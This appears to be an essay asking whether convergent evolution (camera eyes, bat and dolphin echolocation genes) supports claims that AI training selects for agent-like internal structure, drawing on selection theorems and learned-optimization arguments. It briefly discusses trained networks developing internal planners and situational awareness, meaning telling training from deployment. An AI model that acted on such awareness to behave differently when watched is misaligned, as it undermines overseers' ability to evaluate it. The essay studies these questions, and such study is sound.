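# Does convergent evolution support claims that training selects for agent-like structure?

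## The claim about training and the argument from evolution

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have very different ancestors but similar body shapes, because both chase fish through water. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, treat such cases as evidence about machine learning. They claim that any process that optimizes hard enough for success at difficult tasks, whether natural selection or the training of a neural network, will tend to produce things with the internal organization of an agent.

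A system has *agent-like structure* if it has separate internal parts that serve as a world model, a represented goal, and a process that uses both to select actions. A *world model* is internal information from which the system can predict what follows from its possible actions. A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action toward it, so that changing the state changes the behavior. A traditional chess program has all three parts. It uses stored rules to work out the position after any move, ranks positions with a score, and searches for a move that leads to a good one. A thermostat has something like a represented goal, since turning the dial changes what it does, but nothing in it predicts the effect of switching on the boiler.

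The distinction matters for safety because a system's behavior on tested inputs is a poor guide to its behavior on other inputs. When its usual way of reaching an outcome is blocked, a system that plans will probably find another, while a system that relies on habits that happened to work in testing will probably just stop working. That is why *Behavior versus structure*, a short note, attributes the danger to agent structure.

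Natural selection works on populations. Individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, works on a single large function with adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the process many times. Neither procedure starts from a design for the internal structure of what it produces. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay comparing the two, points to conditions under which they are equivalent, though real populations and training runs may not meet them.

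### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed turning the general claim into mathematics. A selection theorem is a result about what internal structure or behavior some kind of selection favors, or what good performance requires. Wentworth wanted results that would cover natural selection, machine learning and economic competition together. He asked three things about any agent: what its parts are, what passes between them, and how these abstract parts correspond to the physical system. A selection theorem can be about the best solutions alone, with a separate assumption that selection gets close to them.

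Wentworth's main existing examples are the coherence theorems. Suppose an agent faces bets, and no other strategy would leave it at least as well off in every outcome and better off in some. Then its choices match those of an agent that assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes and takes the bet with the highest expected utility. The theorems constrain the agent's behavior but don't show whether it contains a utility function, and Wentworth lists the link between the theorems and the agent's internal workings as "behavioral equivalence" only.

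In a review posted under the proposal, the LessWrong user DragonGod objected that coherence theorems assume preferences are fixed over time, complete, and independent of the path by which the agent arrived at its options, which is true of neither humans nor financial markets. The reviewer also doubted that "agent" is the right category for every powerful system, citing language models before any further training as a counterexample. Newer theorems come closer to describing a system's internal structure. For example, Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a system must have world models if it has low average regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable success.

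### The lookup table

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page lists the posts that have since addressed the question.

The standard difficulty is the giant lookup table. Suppose a table lists a strong chess program's reply to every sequence of moves an opponent could make. A machine that looks up its replies in this table plays exactly the same chess, but it has no rules from which to predict anything, no score for positions and no search. Someone would have to rewrite the rows one by one to make it play for a draw.

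An obvious answer is that such a table would be too large to fit inside anything. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calculates how large it must be. A table grows with the number of inputs tested, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. If a tester tries *N* inputs, and all the inputs and outputs differ from one another, the table has 2*N* entries and takes up at least 2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits, even under the best possible encoding. For 100 tests that is only about 1,530 bits. But if the program in the box is a million bits long, a little over 31,000 correct answers are enough to show that it is not a table. Tables indexed by whole histories grow much faster. With one yes-or-no observation per step, a hundred steps already require about 10³⁰ rows.

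So brains and neural networks are not literal tables, but many programs are neither tables nor agents. A program can, for example, do a little arithmetic on its input and then look up the rest, and Harwood himself describes his result as a very weak selection theorem. In *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), niplav suggests that language models fall somewhere between tables and agents, as enormous collections of short computations that combine well, with some equally shallow process choosing among them. This would explain, niplav thinks, why such models could be so capable without behaving like relentless optimizers.

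Garrabrant instead answered that something had to fill in the table, and perhaps the only feasible way to do that is to run an agent. The chess table, for example, came from a chess program. His longer conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. This accommodates the table, but an animal that runs on fixed reflexes also has natural selection in its history, and every trained network has gradient descent in its own. If those processes count as the agent, the conjecture holds for all animals and all trained networks regardless of what is inside them, and it no longer bears on whether training puts a planner in the network.

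A commenter on a later post by Wentworth imagined a computer that sends out simple robots every day, each following a fixed policy, and then makes more copies of the ones that gathered the most material. If this system has a world model, it is spread across the whole system. Engineers then speed up the process by training a predictor of how well any policy would do and searching for policies that it scores highly. The system now clearly contains a world model and a planner, but both are in the central computer, and the robots can be as simple as before.

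Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) rules out the appeal to history by requiring the structure to be in the system itself. Wentworth wants a proof that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or the optimization gets stronger. He uses "search" to mean a part that accepts any of a broad range of goals, returns a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with its surroundings, rather than a procedure that tries every action in turn. The world model must be separate in the same way, taking in observations and answering queries from the search. He gives "zero credit" to theorems that establish only equivalent behavior. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof, and the page *Agent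 structure problem* still describes the claim as a "pre-formal conjecture".

The demand for separate parts may be too strong. The same commenter sketched an algorithm that starts with a plan, samples many possible worlds, and scores each by how well it fits the evidence. It then adjusts the plan slightly toward what would work in each world, giving more weight to worlds that fit better. After enough repetitions, it reaches the plan that a system with a separate modeler and planner would have chosen, without ever storing a picture of what the world is like, though it needs more computation. A theorem might therefore have to be about efficient systems, and nobody has shown that the most efficient version separates modeling from planning.

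Biology offers limited help here, because the parts are hard to see even in very small organisms. The bacterium *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient, and biologists readily talk about its information and its goals. But Wentworth pointed out in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP, that the models they write down are simple dynamical systems with some feedback loops, and that there is no method for deriving a goal or a world model from them. In large brains, according to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the parts that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles and store memories. If that is right, even the best biological candidates for agency fit Wentworth's description only loosely.

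### Reasons to expect a planner

Wentworth nonetheless expects the answer to Garrabrant's question to be yes for evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments. He bases this on how selection finds solutions, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021).

One argument that training selects for internal search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that brought the idea of optimizers inside trained networks into wide use. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings of the options, or ten bits of optimization. Training can do this narrowing in advance, or the trained system can do it while running. Any narrowing done in training has to suit every environment the system will meet. A delivery robot that works in one town can have its route built in, but one that must work in any town can't choose a route until it has the map. If the best choice varies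 a lot, and the system can predict it from what it observes, it is better to let the system choose while running. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, adds that gradient descent tends to find solutions that are simple and useful in many settings, and that a general search procedure is both.

This seems to me the wrong place to stop, since a thermostat also leaves its choice until it has a reading.

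Varied environments favor systems that respond to data, but they favor search only when there are too many possible situations for stored responses to cover. How often animals or networks face that many situations is an empirical question.

Wentworth's other reasons concern modularity, the division of a system into parts with narrow connections. Organisms are modular at many scales. For example, researchers can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits and make it follow a different chemical. In simulations, goals that vary in a modular way lead to the evolution of modular systems. Wentworth also argues that selection can only find broad peaks, meaning designs that survive small changes to their parameters, and that modular designs have broader peaks. His calculation seems to support the opposite conclusion. He measures breadth by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, which for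 two parameters is *f*₁₁*f*₂₂ − *f*₁₂², and notes that interaction between the parameters (the *f*₁₂ term) makes it smaller. But a smaller determinant means a broader peak. With both curvatures at 1, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.8 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.36 and makes the near-optimal region about two-thirds larger. The peak does get narrower in its steepest direction, so some version of the argument may still work. Even then, a proof that selection favors modules, such as livers, would not show that any module is a world model or a goal.

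### Two arguments from biology

Because the mathematics is unfinished, the argument depends more on evidence from living things, so the difference between convergence and homology is essential. Homology is similarity that comes from a common ancestor. Many animals inherited their hooves, so a thousand hooved species may represent a single origin. Convergence is similarity that arises from several separate origins, and only separate origins count as repeated trials.

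The argument from convergence runs as follows:

1. Agent-like structure has originated many times in separate lineages.
2. The best explanation of these repeated origins is a common selection pressure.
3. Training puts artificial networks under the same pressure.
4. Therefore training will tend to produce agent-like structure in them.

The argument from optimality does without repeated origins:

1. Strong selection yields near-optimal behavior.
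2. Near-optimal behavior, across a wide enough range of situations, needs agent-like structure.
3. Training is strong selection for performance.
4. Therefore strongly trained systems will have agent-like structure.

The two arguments can fail separately. Finding that planning evolved only once would not affect the argument from optimality, and planning might have evolved many times even if animals behave far from optimally. But both arguments have a premise about structure, and biologists mostly observe behavior. An animal that forages almost perfectly supports the first premise of the argument from optimality but not the second.

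### Basins, attractors and contingency

In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) make the case for learning about AI from convergence. They imagine alien scientists from another universe who have three-dimensional models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, but no knowledge of our physics. They guess that the aliens could recover a decent amount of physics just from seeing which shapes recur. People thinking about advanced AI are in a similar position, they suggest, since nobody yet has the "physics" of intelligence. The analogy is good, but the aliens can see the animals' shapes, while we mostly observe only the behavior of minds.

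Their description of convergence has three elements. The *selection pressures* on sharks and dolphins are the laws of hydrodynamics and the need to swim fast and efficiently. The *attractor state* is the body shape these pressures push toward. The *basin* is the set of starting points and ways of life from which the pressures lead to that shape, in this case a certain way of hunting fish in water. An attractor covers only some features of an organism, so sharks and dolphins can share a body shape but differ in much else.

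They warn that convergence is always contingent on something. Invertebrates that hunt in the sea do not evolve shark-like bodies, so entry to this basin seems to require a backbone. Outcomes vary little within a basin, which makes convergence unusually predictive, but it can be very hard to tell where the basin ends. *Contingency*, a follow-up from Kulveit's research group, uses trees as an example. Trees evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which have internal tissue for carrying water and which arose once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. If vascular plants had never arisen, there might be no trees. The basin's boundary also depends on how a tree is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, the basin shrinks to the seed plants.

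The same exercise raises a difficulty when applied to agents. Wentworth noted in his search for new theorems that organisms that stay in one place do not usually develop brains. Whatever pressure produces planning may therefore apply only to things that move around and are affected by the results. It is far from obvious whether a network that learns by predicting text meets those conditions. *Contingency* raises the similar possibility that situational awareness, a system's ability to tell training from deployment and reason about itself, readily emerges only in systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions.

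Kulveit and Hadshar propose two ways of using convergence despite this. The first is to look for attractors that recur across biology, culture and technology. They reason that the further back one must go to find the contingency an attractor depends on, the more likely AI is to fall within its basin. The second is to guess at a pressure, predict where it should operate, and check. One of their examples is multicellularity, which probably evolved at least 11 times. The candidate pressure is specialization and trade, which also divides labor in economies. It should be weaker where coordination is hard or where a single individual can easily scale up. They expect that advanced AI systems, like organisms, may be made of parts that are themselves goal-directed.

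Intelligence is another example, but a weaker one. They list primates, apes, corvids, cetaceans and elephants as separate cases. But apes are primates, and all of these animals except corvids are mammals that share much of their brain anatomy, so similarities due to common ancestry have to be excluded before the cases can count as repeated trials. They mention the hypothesis that social life drives the process, because a bigger brain gives diminishing returns in a fixed environment, while rivals with similar minds keep increasing the intelligence needed to compete. If so, the basin would depend on the presence of other minds. They also include sentience, but describe that discussion as highly speculative.

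They accept that biology is very different from AI, but reply that evolution has had billions of years to try out control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as bodies. Very wide convergence in those areas probably reflects pressures that apply to AI too. This reply is fair where the convergence is in fact that wide. They also say that alignment researchers often assume convergence without showing it, for instance when those researchers expect any sufficiently intelligent system to have coherent goals or to seek power. They add that the relevant basins may not extend to advanced AI.

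The biology supports their hopes least in the case of agency. Agency arises in many different animals, but they observe that most animals do not seem strongly agentic. To predict what an animal will do, one usually needs to know its instincts, habits and limits as well as its apparent goal. They write that the attractor "doesn't seem very pointy". Their preliminary guess is that coherent pursuit of goals takes extra information processing, which often brings too little benefit to justify the resources it uses. The implication for AI is unclear, since training might reduce the resources this processing needs, or might reward shortcuts as evolution did. They measure agency by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system is more agentic the more useful it is to describe it as an agent. By that measure, the lookup table that plays chess is as much an agent as the program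 that filled it in.

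## Camera eyes and echolocation

The eye is the usual first example of convergence. Octopuses and humans both have what biologists call camera eyes, with an iris, a lens and a dark chamber with a retina at the back. But the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had at most a few light-sensitive spots. Box jellyfish and some spiders, snails and swimming worms also have camera eyes.

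In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr compared the fine structure of light-sensing organs across the animal kingdom and estimated that these organs had originated independently at least 40 times, and possibly 65 times or more. Many of the organs they counted are patches or cups that can tell light from dark and perhaps the rough direction of the light, though writers often quote the estimate as the number of times "the eye" evolved. Eyes that form an image are much rarer. In a 1992 review, Michael Land and Russell Fernald found them in only six of the 33 or so animal phyla, the broadest groups of animals, though those six include about 96% of known species.

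### From a flat patch to a lens

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger showed in 1994 how a camera eye could evolve through small improvements. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer above and a dark layer below. They then changed its shape in steps of 1%, each of which made vision sharper.

First the patch sinks into a cup, and its rim shades some of the cells from light on one side. Once the cup is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening helps more than deepening the cup, and the eye becomes a pinhole camera. A smaller pinhole gives a sharper image but admits less light, so narrowing it soon stops helping. The next improvement is a lens, which begins as a slight concentration of protein in the jelly near the opening. Its refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light, rises from 1.35 to 1.52 at the center, and the proportions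 of the eye shift until the image falls on the retina.

The whole sequence takes 1,829 steps. Each step multiplies some length or concentration by 1.01, so the total change is 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million-fold. To convert this into time, Nilsson and Pelger assumed that half the variation in a trait is heritable, that individuals differ by about 1%, and that selection is weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The trait's average then changes by 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.005%, per generation. At that rate, an 80-million-fold change takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for a small animal that breeds every year.

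This is a calculation showing that a path of successive improvements exists, with a cautious estimate of how long evolution would take to follow it. Popular accounts have described it as a computer simulation of evolution, but it contains no population and no mutations.

The calculation also treats sharpness as success, whereas natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring. A sharper image helps only an animal with the nerves to use it. The nautilus, a relative of the octopus, still has a pinhole eye, although even a crude lens would give it a much better image. Box jellyfish have excellent lenses, but in 2005 Nilsson and several colleagues found that the lenses of one species focus light well behind the retina, so the jellyfish sees only a blur. A blur is probably enough for it to steer around large objects such as mangrove roots. The jellyfish has no central brain, so even a good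 lens is poor evidence for sophisticated processing behind it.

### Other ways to see

Octopus and vertebrate eyes have a similar overall layout but differ in most of their parts. A vertebrate's light receptors point away from the light, which must pass through layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibers run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which is why people have a blind spot. An octopus's receptors face the light and its nerve fibers leave from behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. Light makes an octopus's receptors more electrically active but reduces the signal from a vertebrate's.

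The two eyes also develop differently. A vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain and does a good deal of visual processing itself, while an octopus retina forms from the skin and sends its signals to large lobes behind the eye. Mammals focus by changing the shape of the lens, and octopuses by moving it back and forth. The lens proteins have different origins too, with much of an octopus lens made of proteins related to an enzyme that breaks down toxins. Someone who knew only that both animals can find a crab by sight could not infer these differences.

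Insects and many crustaceans use a different plan altogether. Their compound eyes have hundreds or thousands of small units, each with its own lens, pointing in slightly different directions. This design scales badly. Suppose an eye has to separate directions that differ by a small angle *θ*, measured in radians. Light of wavelength *λ* spreads out after passing through a lens of width *D*, which blurs the image by an angle of about *λ*/*D*, so each lens must be at least *λ*/*θ* wide. Neighboring lenses must also point *θ* apart, and on an eye of radius *R* this means that *R* = *D*/*θ*. Putting the two together gives

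*R* = *λ*/*θ*².

A compound eye needs a radius of about 1.6 millimeters to resolve one degree in green light, which is reasonable for a large insect. To resolve a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the sharpness of human vision, it would need a radius of about 6 meters. A camera eye can match that sharpness with one lens a little under 2 millimeters wide, because the same lens serves every direction.

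At the size of an insect the penalty is small, and a compound eye gives a very wide field of view. But insects probably also keep compound eyes for a historical reason. Each step on Nilsson and Pelger's path from a flat patch of cells improves vision, and nobody has found a similar path from a fly's eye to an octopus's. A lineage that began to convert would probably see worse for a long time before it saw better. In Kulveit and Hadshar's terms, the same selection pressure has at least two attractors, and a lineage's history helps determine which one it reaches.

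### Shared genes and the number of trials

Eyes that evolved separately also share some ancestry. Every animal eye detects light with opsins, a family of proteins that hold a light-sensitive molecule made from vitamin A. Opsins probably evolved once, before the ancestors of jellyfish split from those of most other animals. In 2004 Detlev Arendt and colleagues found that a marine worm has both kinds of receptor cell, the octopus kind in its eyes and the vertebrate kind in its brain. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans probably had both kinds too, and the two lineages came to use different ones in their main eyes.

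*Pax6* is a gene that switches on other genes during eye development. Mice with damaged copies have small eyes or none, and people with one damaged copy usually lack most of the iris. In 1994 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel found that the fly gene *eyeless*, whose failure can leave flies without eyes, is a version of the same gene. The next year the laboratory activated *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae that normally become wings, legs and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene had the same effect in flies, but the eyes it produced were compound fly eyes, so *Pax6* triggers eye development without determining which kind of eye forms.

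Biologists call this *deep homology*, meaning that organs evolved separately but used genetic machinery inherited from a common ancestor. Gehring went further and argued that all animal eyes descend from a single prototype. That seems too strong, since *Pax6* also helps build the brain and nose, and box jellyfish grow lens eyes without it, apparently using a related gene. Still, the 40 or more origins of eyes are not fully independent trials, because the lineages inherited some of the same genetic machinery.

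Suppose eight lineages have eyes, and the question is whether the genetic toolkit for eyes arises easily. If it does, a lineage without the toolkit has a 90% chance of evolving it over some long period, compared with 10% if it doesn't. Once a lineage has the toolkit, its chance of evolving an eye is the same on both hypotheses.

If all eight lineages began without the toolkit, each favors the first hypothesis by 9 to 1, and together they favor it by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. If all eight inherited the toolkit from one ancestor, it arose only once, and the evidence is 9 to 1. Two separate origins of the toolkit would make it 81 to 1. The eight eyes are still good evidence that animals *with* the toolkit readily evolve eyes, but they don't show how readily the toolkit itself evolves, so counting them separately greatly overstates the evidence for that earlier step.

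### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have argued over what convergence implies about evolution as a whole. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossil marine animals about 508 million years old. He thought luck had largely determined which of those animals left descendants, and that a second run would produce a very different world, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of the fossils, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, prominently including camera eyes, and argued from them that something like human intelligence is close to inevitable.

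The two men disagree partly because they describe outcomes at different levels of detail. Gould accepted that the laws of nature limit the general forms of organisms, but he thought the limits were too loose to determine the details, and he counted the existence of a human-like species as a detail. A second run of evolution that produced many eyes but no people would be consistent with his view.

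Microbiologists can rerun short stretches of evolution with replicate populations of bacteria, but nobody can rerun 500 million years of it. The philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal argued in 2015 that convergent lineages can serve as natural experiments instead, but only under certain conditions. The lineages must be independent, meaning their resemblance can't come merely from inheriting the same way of developing. The similarity must also be specific, because almost any two lineages would share some way of detecting light. And it should hold across a wide range of organisms to count as law-like.

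Convergence is stronger evidence of a general pattern when the lineages are more independent. Marine sticklebacks have moved into freshwater lakes many times and have repeatedly lost most of their bony armor. But in many of the lakes they did so through the same ancient variant of a single gene, which their marine ancestors already carried. The repeated loss is therefore good evidence about sticklebacks in lakes but very little evidence about fish in general. The camera eye is stronger evidence because its layout is specific and the lineages that share it, such as those of octopuses and humans, are extremely distant, even if they have opsins in common. Two neural networks with the same architecture and training data are more like sticklebacks in two lakes than like an octopus and a human, so a structure found in both is weaker evidence of a general pattern.

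### Echolocation and prestin

An echolocating animal makes a sound and uses the echoes to work out what is around it. Bats that call from the larynx produce pulses of 0.3 to 300 milliseconds at 8 to 210 kilohertz, according to Teeling, Dool and Springer. Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz. Bats and toothed whales have by far the most sophisticated systems, but some birds, shrews and even humans also echolocate in some form, according to McGrath (2020) in *Highlight—Blind as a Bat?*. These animals make their sounds in very different ways.

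| Group | Source of the sound | Typical sound |
|---|---|---|
| Yangochiroptera, a large suborder of bats | Larynx | Short calls that sweep across many frequencies |
| Horseshoe bats and their relatives | Larynx | Often long calls at a nearly constant frequency |
| *Rousettus* fruit bats | Tongue | Short clicks |
| Toothed whales, including dolphins | Lips of tissue in the nasal passages | Short clicks that leave through a fatty organ in the forehead |
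| Oilbirds and some swiftlets | Syrinx, the voice organ of birds | Clicks that humans can hear |

It is uncertain how many times echolocation evolved, even among bats. Horseshoe bats echolocate, but they are more closely related to Old World fruit bats, most of which do not, than to the Yangochiroptera, which do. Either calling from the larynx evolved twice, or it evolved once and the fruit bats lost it. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales*, count three independent lineages of echolocators, two of them bats. Xu (2021), in *Genome-wide convergent analyses and transgenic evidence*, argues for one origin in bats. Xu reasoned that if the ancestor of all bats echolocated, its hearing genes should share more changes with the dolphin's.

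The physics of sound explains some of the convergence in behavior. The review *Bat echolocation calls* points out that theory from acoustics and sonar engineering gives a strong basis for predicting how well a call will work, and that the length, frequency and timing of calls are related to a bat's way of life. Human engineers also developed sonar, which works without a cochlea. Evidence for a single underlying mechanism therefore has to come from something other than behavior, and biologists looked for it in the genes for hearing.

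Prestin is a protein in the outer hair cells of the mammalian inner ear. It changes shape when the voltage across the cell's membrane changes, so the cells lengthen and shorten in time with a sound and amplify it. This makes hearing more sensitive and better at separating frequencies. A family tree built from one protein should roughly match the family tree of the species. But Zhang (2023) recounts in *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* that a tree built from prestin places echolocating bats with echolocating whales and leaves out the bats that don't echolocate. Experiments have since confirmed that the shared changes affect how prestin works. Zhang adds that such experiments are uncommon, and that most studies stop after finding matching sequences.

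Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other hearing genes. One of them, *Cdh23*, helps build the fine links between the sensory hairs of the inner ear. A tree based only on silent changes in its DNA, which don't alter the protein, matched the accepted species tree almost exactly, but a tree based on the protein sequence wrongly grouped the echolocators together. A mistake about which species are related should have affected both trees, so the grouping must come from changes to the protein.

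The dolphin shares 21 changes in *Cdh23* with the horseshoe bats' lineage but only one with the Yangochiroptera, and that is the only change all three groups share. The two bat groups share only four changes. So even in a gene with a strong signal, the three groups mostly changed in different ways.

Shen and colleagues had also chosen their genes because of their role in hearing. Two unrelated proteins can easily change in the same way by chance, because each position has only 20 possible amino acids. The number of shared changes was well above what Shen and colleagues calculated would occur by chance, but Zhang notes that early versions of such calculations gave too many false positives because they ignored that different sites tend to hold different amino acids.

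### The search across the genome

In 2013 Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues, in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, extended the search to 2,326 genes in 22 mammals. For each amino acid position, they calculated how well the data fit the accepted family tree and how well they fit a deliberately false one, in which the echolocating bats and the dolphin form a single family. The score was the difference between the two:

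score = log-likelihood on the true tree − log-likelihood on the false tree.

A negative score means that the false tree fits better, and Parker and colleagues took this as a sign of convergence.

On average, 392 genes fit the false tree better. Prestin ranked 22nd of the 2,326, which suggested that the method worked. The 21 genes linked to hearing or deafness scored more strongly than random sets of genes, and 75 vision genes showed a similar but weaker tendency. Parker and colleagues concluded that nearly 200 genes had signatures of convergence and that natural selection had often caused it. If they were right, the convergence in echolocation extended to the genes.

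Science News' *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way to allow echolocation* reported criticism that the study's methods were "fundamentally incapable" of separating genes that had evolved for echolocation from genes that had changed with no noticeable effect. The study needed a better null model, an estimate of how much similarity would appear without shared selection. Comparisons between trained neural networks need one for the same reason.

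In *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data* (2015), Thomas and Hahn compared 6,400 genes across nine mammals. For every pair of species, they counted convergent changes, where both lineages had switched to the same amino acid at the same site, and divergent changes, where both had switched at the same site but to different amino acids. Across all the pairs, the two counts had a squared correlation of 0.88. The number of divergent changes therefore predicts how much convergence to expect between any two mammals, whether or not they have anything special in common. The echolocating bat and the dolphin did not have more convergent changes than this predicts.

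The clearest comparison is with the cow, which does not echolocate but is fairly closely related to the dolphin. The cow and the dolphin are equally distant relatives of the bat.

| | Bat and dolphin | Bat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent changes | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Sensory genes among them | 22 | 22 |
| Share of these genes with signs of positive selection in both lineages | 6.63% | 8.05% |

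More than half of the genes in the bat and dolphin list, 738 of them, are also in the bat and cow list. Only 14 genes had convergent changes in the echolocating pair and no other pair, and none of them has a known role in the senses.

Of the 6,400 genes, 105 were sensory genes, so a random draw of 1,372 would include about 22 of them. The equal numbers of sensory genes therefore don't favor echolocation, even though 22 is a larger share of 1,372 than of 1,951.

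Thomas and Hahn also rechecked the 117 genes that Parker and colleagues had ranked highest for bats and dolphins. Only 19 contained any convergent change in the new data. In the original data, none contained a change that all the echolocating bats shared with the dolphin. A false tree can fit a gene better for reasons unrelated to convergence, so the score often measured something else.

Zhengting Zou and Jianzhi Zhang reached the same conclusion independently in 2015. Thomas and Hahn found that the scores for bats and dolphins had the same distribution as the scores for bats and cows, which is the hardest of their findings to reconcile with the original study. The number of convergent genes also varies with the method. *Adaptive convergence at the genomic level*, a later review, lists about 200 for bats and whales from the tree method and 392 from a study that counted changes.

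Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a different control and got a slightly different result. In *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators*, they compared bats with toothed whales and with a baleen whale, which does not echolocate. Horseshoe-type bats shared parallel changes with toothed whales in 119 genes and with the baleen whale in 84. For bats with sweeping calls the figures were 94 and 87, and for tongue-clicking bats 96 and 90. All three groups of bats shared changes in more genes with the toothed whales, but the researchers found that almost all of the shared changes were selectively neutral and that they did not cluster in any hearing pathway.

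These findings don't weaken the case for prestin, because a search for excess convergence across thousands of genes can easily miss a trait that depends on a few changes in a few genes. Dong, Wang and Qu (2024), in *WGCCRR*, accept that the genome-wide signal did not hold up, but stress that laboratory tests support particular changes in prestin and that such tests are the real standard for showing that a change matters.

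### Newer searches

Three studies in 2025 reopened the question with methods that look for subtler kinds of similarity.

Allard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast*, built the control into the search by pairing each echolocator with a related species that does not echolocate, a microbat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep. They trained a simple statistical model to separate the echolocators from their partners using 14,509 proteins, with a penalty for every extra site and protein it used. A change that the microbat shares with all its relatives cannot help separate the two groups, because the fruit bat has it too.

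Genes for the perception of sound were strongly overrepresented among the model's top 100 (p < 0.0001 after correction for the number of categories tested). The best earlier result was p = 0.049, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. When Allard and colleagues swapped the labels on one pair, so that the dolphin and the fruit bat were labeled as sharing a trait, the excess of hearing genes disappeared.

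This is better evidence than the 2013 study, but it rests on two pairs of lineages. Allard and colleagues applied the same method to a form of photosynthesis that evolved repeatedly in grasses. They trained the model on six pairs and tested it on grasses from other lineages, which it classified correctly. No echolocating mammal lineages are left over for such a test, so the evidence is a list of genes that includes suspiciously many hearing genes. Allard and colleagues call this kind of evidence "arguably circumstantial".

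Zou, who had helped to overturn the original claim, returned to the problem with two different collaborations. The classic example of convergence in prestin is an identical change in bats and whales, from asparagine to threonine at position 7. Because different amino acids can do the same job, one of the collaborations, Chen and Zou (2025), looked for changes to amino acids with similar size, charge or polarity in *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties Underlying the Organismal Adaptive Convergent Evolution*. At one site in *PIEZO2*, a gene mice need for ultrasonic hearing, most mammals have valine, while echolocating bats mostly have glycine and toothed whales have alanine. Both replacements are smaller than valine, but a search for identical changes would miss this similarity.

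Chen and Zou also ran a control with cattle and their relatives in place of the whales, and again found more convergent genes in the control. But in the comparison with whales, 51 functional categories had stood out only when they grouped amino acids by their properties, and none of the 51 stood out in the control. They then searched the literature and found that many of the genes in these categories had links to hearing or vision. This last step is weak, because a determined search will find a link to hearing for a great many genes. The comparison with cattle is more convincing, because it separates any convergence related to echolocation from the general level of convergence.

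The other study, *Language models reveal a complex sequence basis for adaptive convergent evolution of protein functions* (Cao, Zhang and Zou, 2025), compared whole proteins instead of individual sites. It used protein language models, which are neural networks that learn statistical patterns from large numbers of protein sequences and turn each protein into a list of numbers called an embedding. In four known cases, proteins that had converged in function had similar embeddings even though no individual sites had converged. Applied to bats and toothed whales, the method identified both known and new candidate genes, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Tool ACEP to Unravel Molecular Mechanisms of Convergent Evolution* (2025) mentions electric charge density as one of the properties involved. Similar embeddings only suggest similar function, so experiments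 would have to show that the new candidates affect hearing.

### Levels of description

Whether bats and dolphins have converged therefore depends on the level of description. Both hunt by echo and hear ultrasound with versions of an ear inherited from the same early mammals, but their organs for producing sound have little in common. Most of their proteins are no more alike than a bat's and a cow's, apart from those encoded by a few hearing genes, of which prestin is the best established example.

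Agent-like structure belongs somewhere in the middle of this range. It is a matter of which parts a system has and what they do, like an eye having a lens and a retina. Two systems can share it without having the same neurons or weights. Eyes show that lineages can converge at this level, which happens because only a few optical arrangements can form an image. An eye can use a pinhole, a lens, a curved mirror like a scallop's, or an array of small units like a fly's. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to choose good actions, so two animals that both choose well may be no more alike inside than an octopus's eye and a fly's.

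## Internal compasses and maps in brains and trained networks

Biologists usually have to guess how an animal's mind works from its behavior. The sense of direction is an exception. Neuroscientists can watch the neurons that store a fruit fly's heading while the fly turns, and can replace the stored heading with a false one. Fish and mammals have similar neurons, so the internal compass may be the best example of a piece of a world model that evolved more than once.

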